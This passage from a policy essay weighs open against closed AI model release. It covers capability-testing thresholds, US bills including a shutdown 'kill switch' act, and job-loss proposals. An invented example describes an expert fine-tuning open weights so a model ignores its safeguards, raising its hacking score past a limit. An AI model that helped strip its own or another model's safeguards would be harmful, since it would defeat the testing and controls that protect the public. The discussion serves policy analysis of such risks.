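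An invented example shows why the same test can lead to different decisions about open and closed release. Testers score how much a model helps with hacking, from 0 to 100, and set the limit at 60. The model scores 45 when its safeguards work, but 70 after an expert has trained it to ignore them. A company can sell access to the model if customers can't remove the safeguards, but it shouldn't publish the weights, because some users will then remove them and have a model that scores above the limit.

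Much of the disagreement about Amodei's third measure therefore depends on what the testers assess. If they test models only as developers deliver them, some open models will pass and become much more dangerous once people modify them. If they assess what an attacker could do with the weights, the strongest open models may fail, even though the same rule applies to closed ones. That wouldn't ban open weights as a category, but it might have much the same effect on a company whose best model failed.

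Tse and colleagues would also set the limit according to how much harm a society can absorb. A country where hospitals update their software within days could accept a more capable model than one where updates take months. But weights cross borders immediately. A developer in Beijing or San Francisco might judge a release safe for its own country without considering the harm it could do to a clinic in Lagos.

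A single careless developer can also undermine the system. Once somebody has published a model that scores 70, a second one adds little risk, so a more careful company has less reason to hold its own back. Özcan and colleagues describe a similar case from 2025, when Anthropic had warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general tests. Those tests don't show that R1 was equally dangerous, but nobody applied a common standard to the two models. This is why Amodei wants testing to be global, and why that will be hard to achieve.

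### What the US government did

Before either letter appeared, the government had restricted closed models. Besides issuing the June order against Anthropic, officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). President Trump also signed an executive order on AI in June, and Amodei welcomed it as a small step towards a greater role for government.

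TheZvi reports that in late July the White House sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for testing frontier models. It was officially voluntary, though TheZvi thinks the companies would have had little choice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was meanwhile meeting developers to discuss how American open models could catch up with Chinese ones. So the administration was trying to promote American open models while it considered restricting Chinese ones, and concern about safety can't explain both.

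Members of Congress introduced two bills at about the same time. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers to publish safety plans and to report on their models, the risks of using them internally, and serious incidents. It would also create an emergency power to shut models down, and require companies with very large revenues and spending on AI to hold licences. Federal rules would permanently replace the states' own, but a single official at the Commerce Department would be in charge of enforcement, and the states couldn't step in if that official did nothing.

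Some defenders of open models objected that a future regulator could lower the bill's thresholds to cover those models. TheZvi replied that no law can always let anyone publish any model and also prevent catastrophes. This is persuasive if publishing a model can cause a catastrophe that nothing else would stop. Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that, because they think governments can prevent most of the harm by strengthening hospitals, banks and power grids.

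The second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is only 15 pages long. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want large AI companies to be able to stop running a model, or cut off its customers, on request or in a crisis. The maximum fine would be roughly $20 million a day, or $600 million a month, which TheZvi thinks a large company might just pay. The bill applies only to models that a company hosts. Open models would be the hardest to stop, but they are exempt in practice because no developer could switch off copies on other people's computers.

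On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI also urged the laboratories to work together on slowing down. In a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would override state laws like theirs.

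American developers could still publish strong models that autumn, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open.

### Jobs as a separate subject

Politicians do discuss jobs and open models together. After meeting Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that July, Senator Mark Warner said they had talked about open-source models and AI's effect on work for new graduates. But the provisions TheZvi describes from the two bills deal with catastrophic risks and shutdowns. Amodei's June proposal would separate the two subjects further by limiting the government's power over releases to the four dangers that testers look for, so officials couldn't block a model because it would put people out of work.

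Amodei still takes job losses seriously. He thinks AI may cause lasting unemployment whatever companies do, because it can substitute for human thinking in general. Comparative advantage, which Zuckerberg relies on, may not protect workers if the change is too fast. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei's suggestion that companies might one day keep paying employees "long after they are no longer providing economic value".

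Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises a separate plan for jobs, with responses that depend on how bad unemployment becomes:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Training grants, wage insurance, and savings accounts that can hold shares in AI companies |
| About 10 percent | More generous unemployment insurance and help for the worst-affected industries |
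| Higher than ever before | New taxes to pay for a basic income, or public ownership of shares |

Wage insurance makes up part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job. A government could adopt any of these measures whether or not developers published their models.

To pay for them, Amodei suggests taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. But a tax on AI developers would raise less as customers switched to open models. In the earlier example, a developer earned $8 a task from a closed service and nothing from an open model. Much of the money would go to the companies that used AI in place of staff. A capital gains tax could still collect some of it when the owners of those companies sold their shares.
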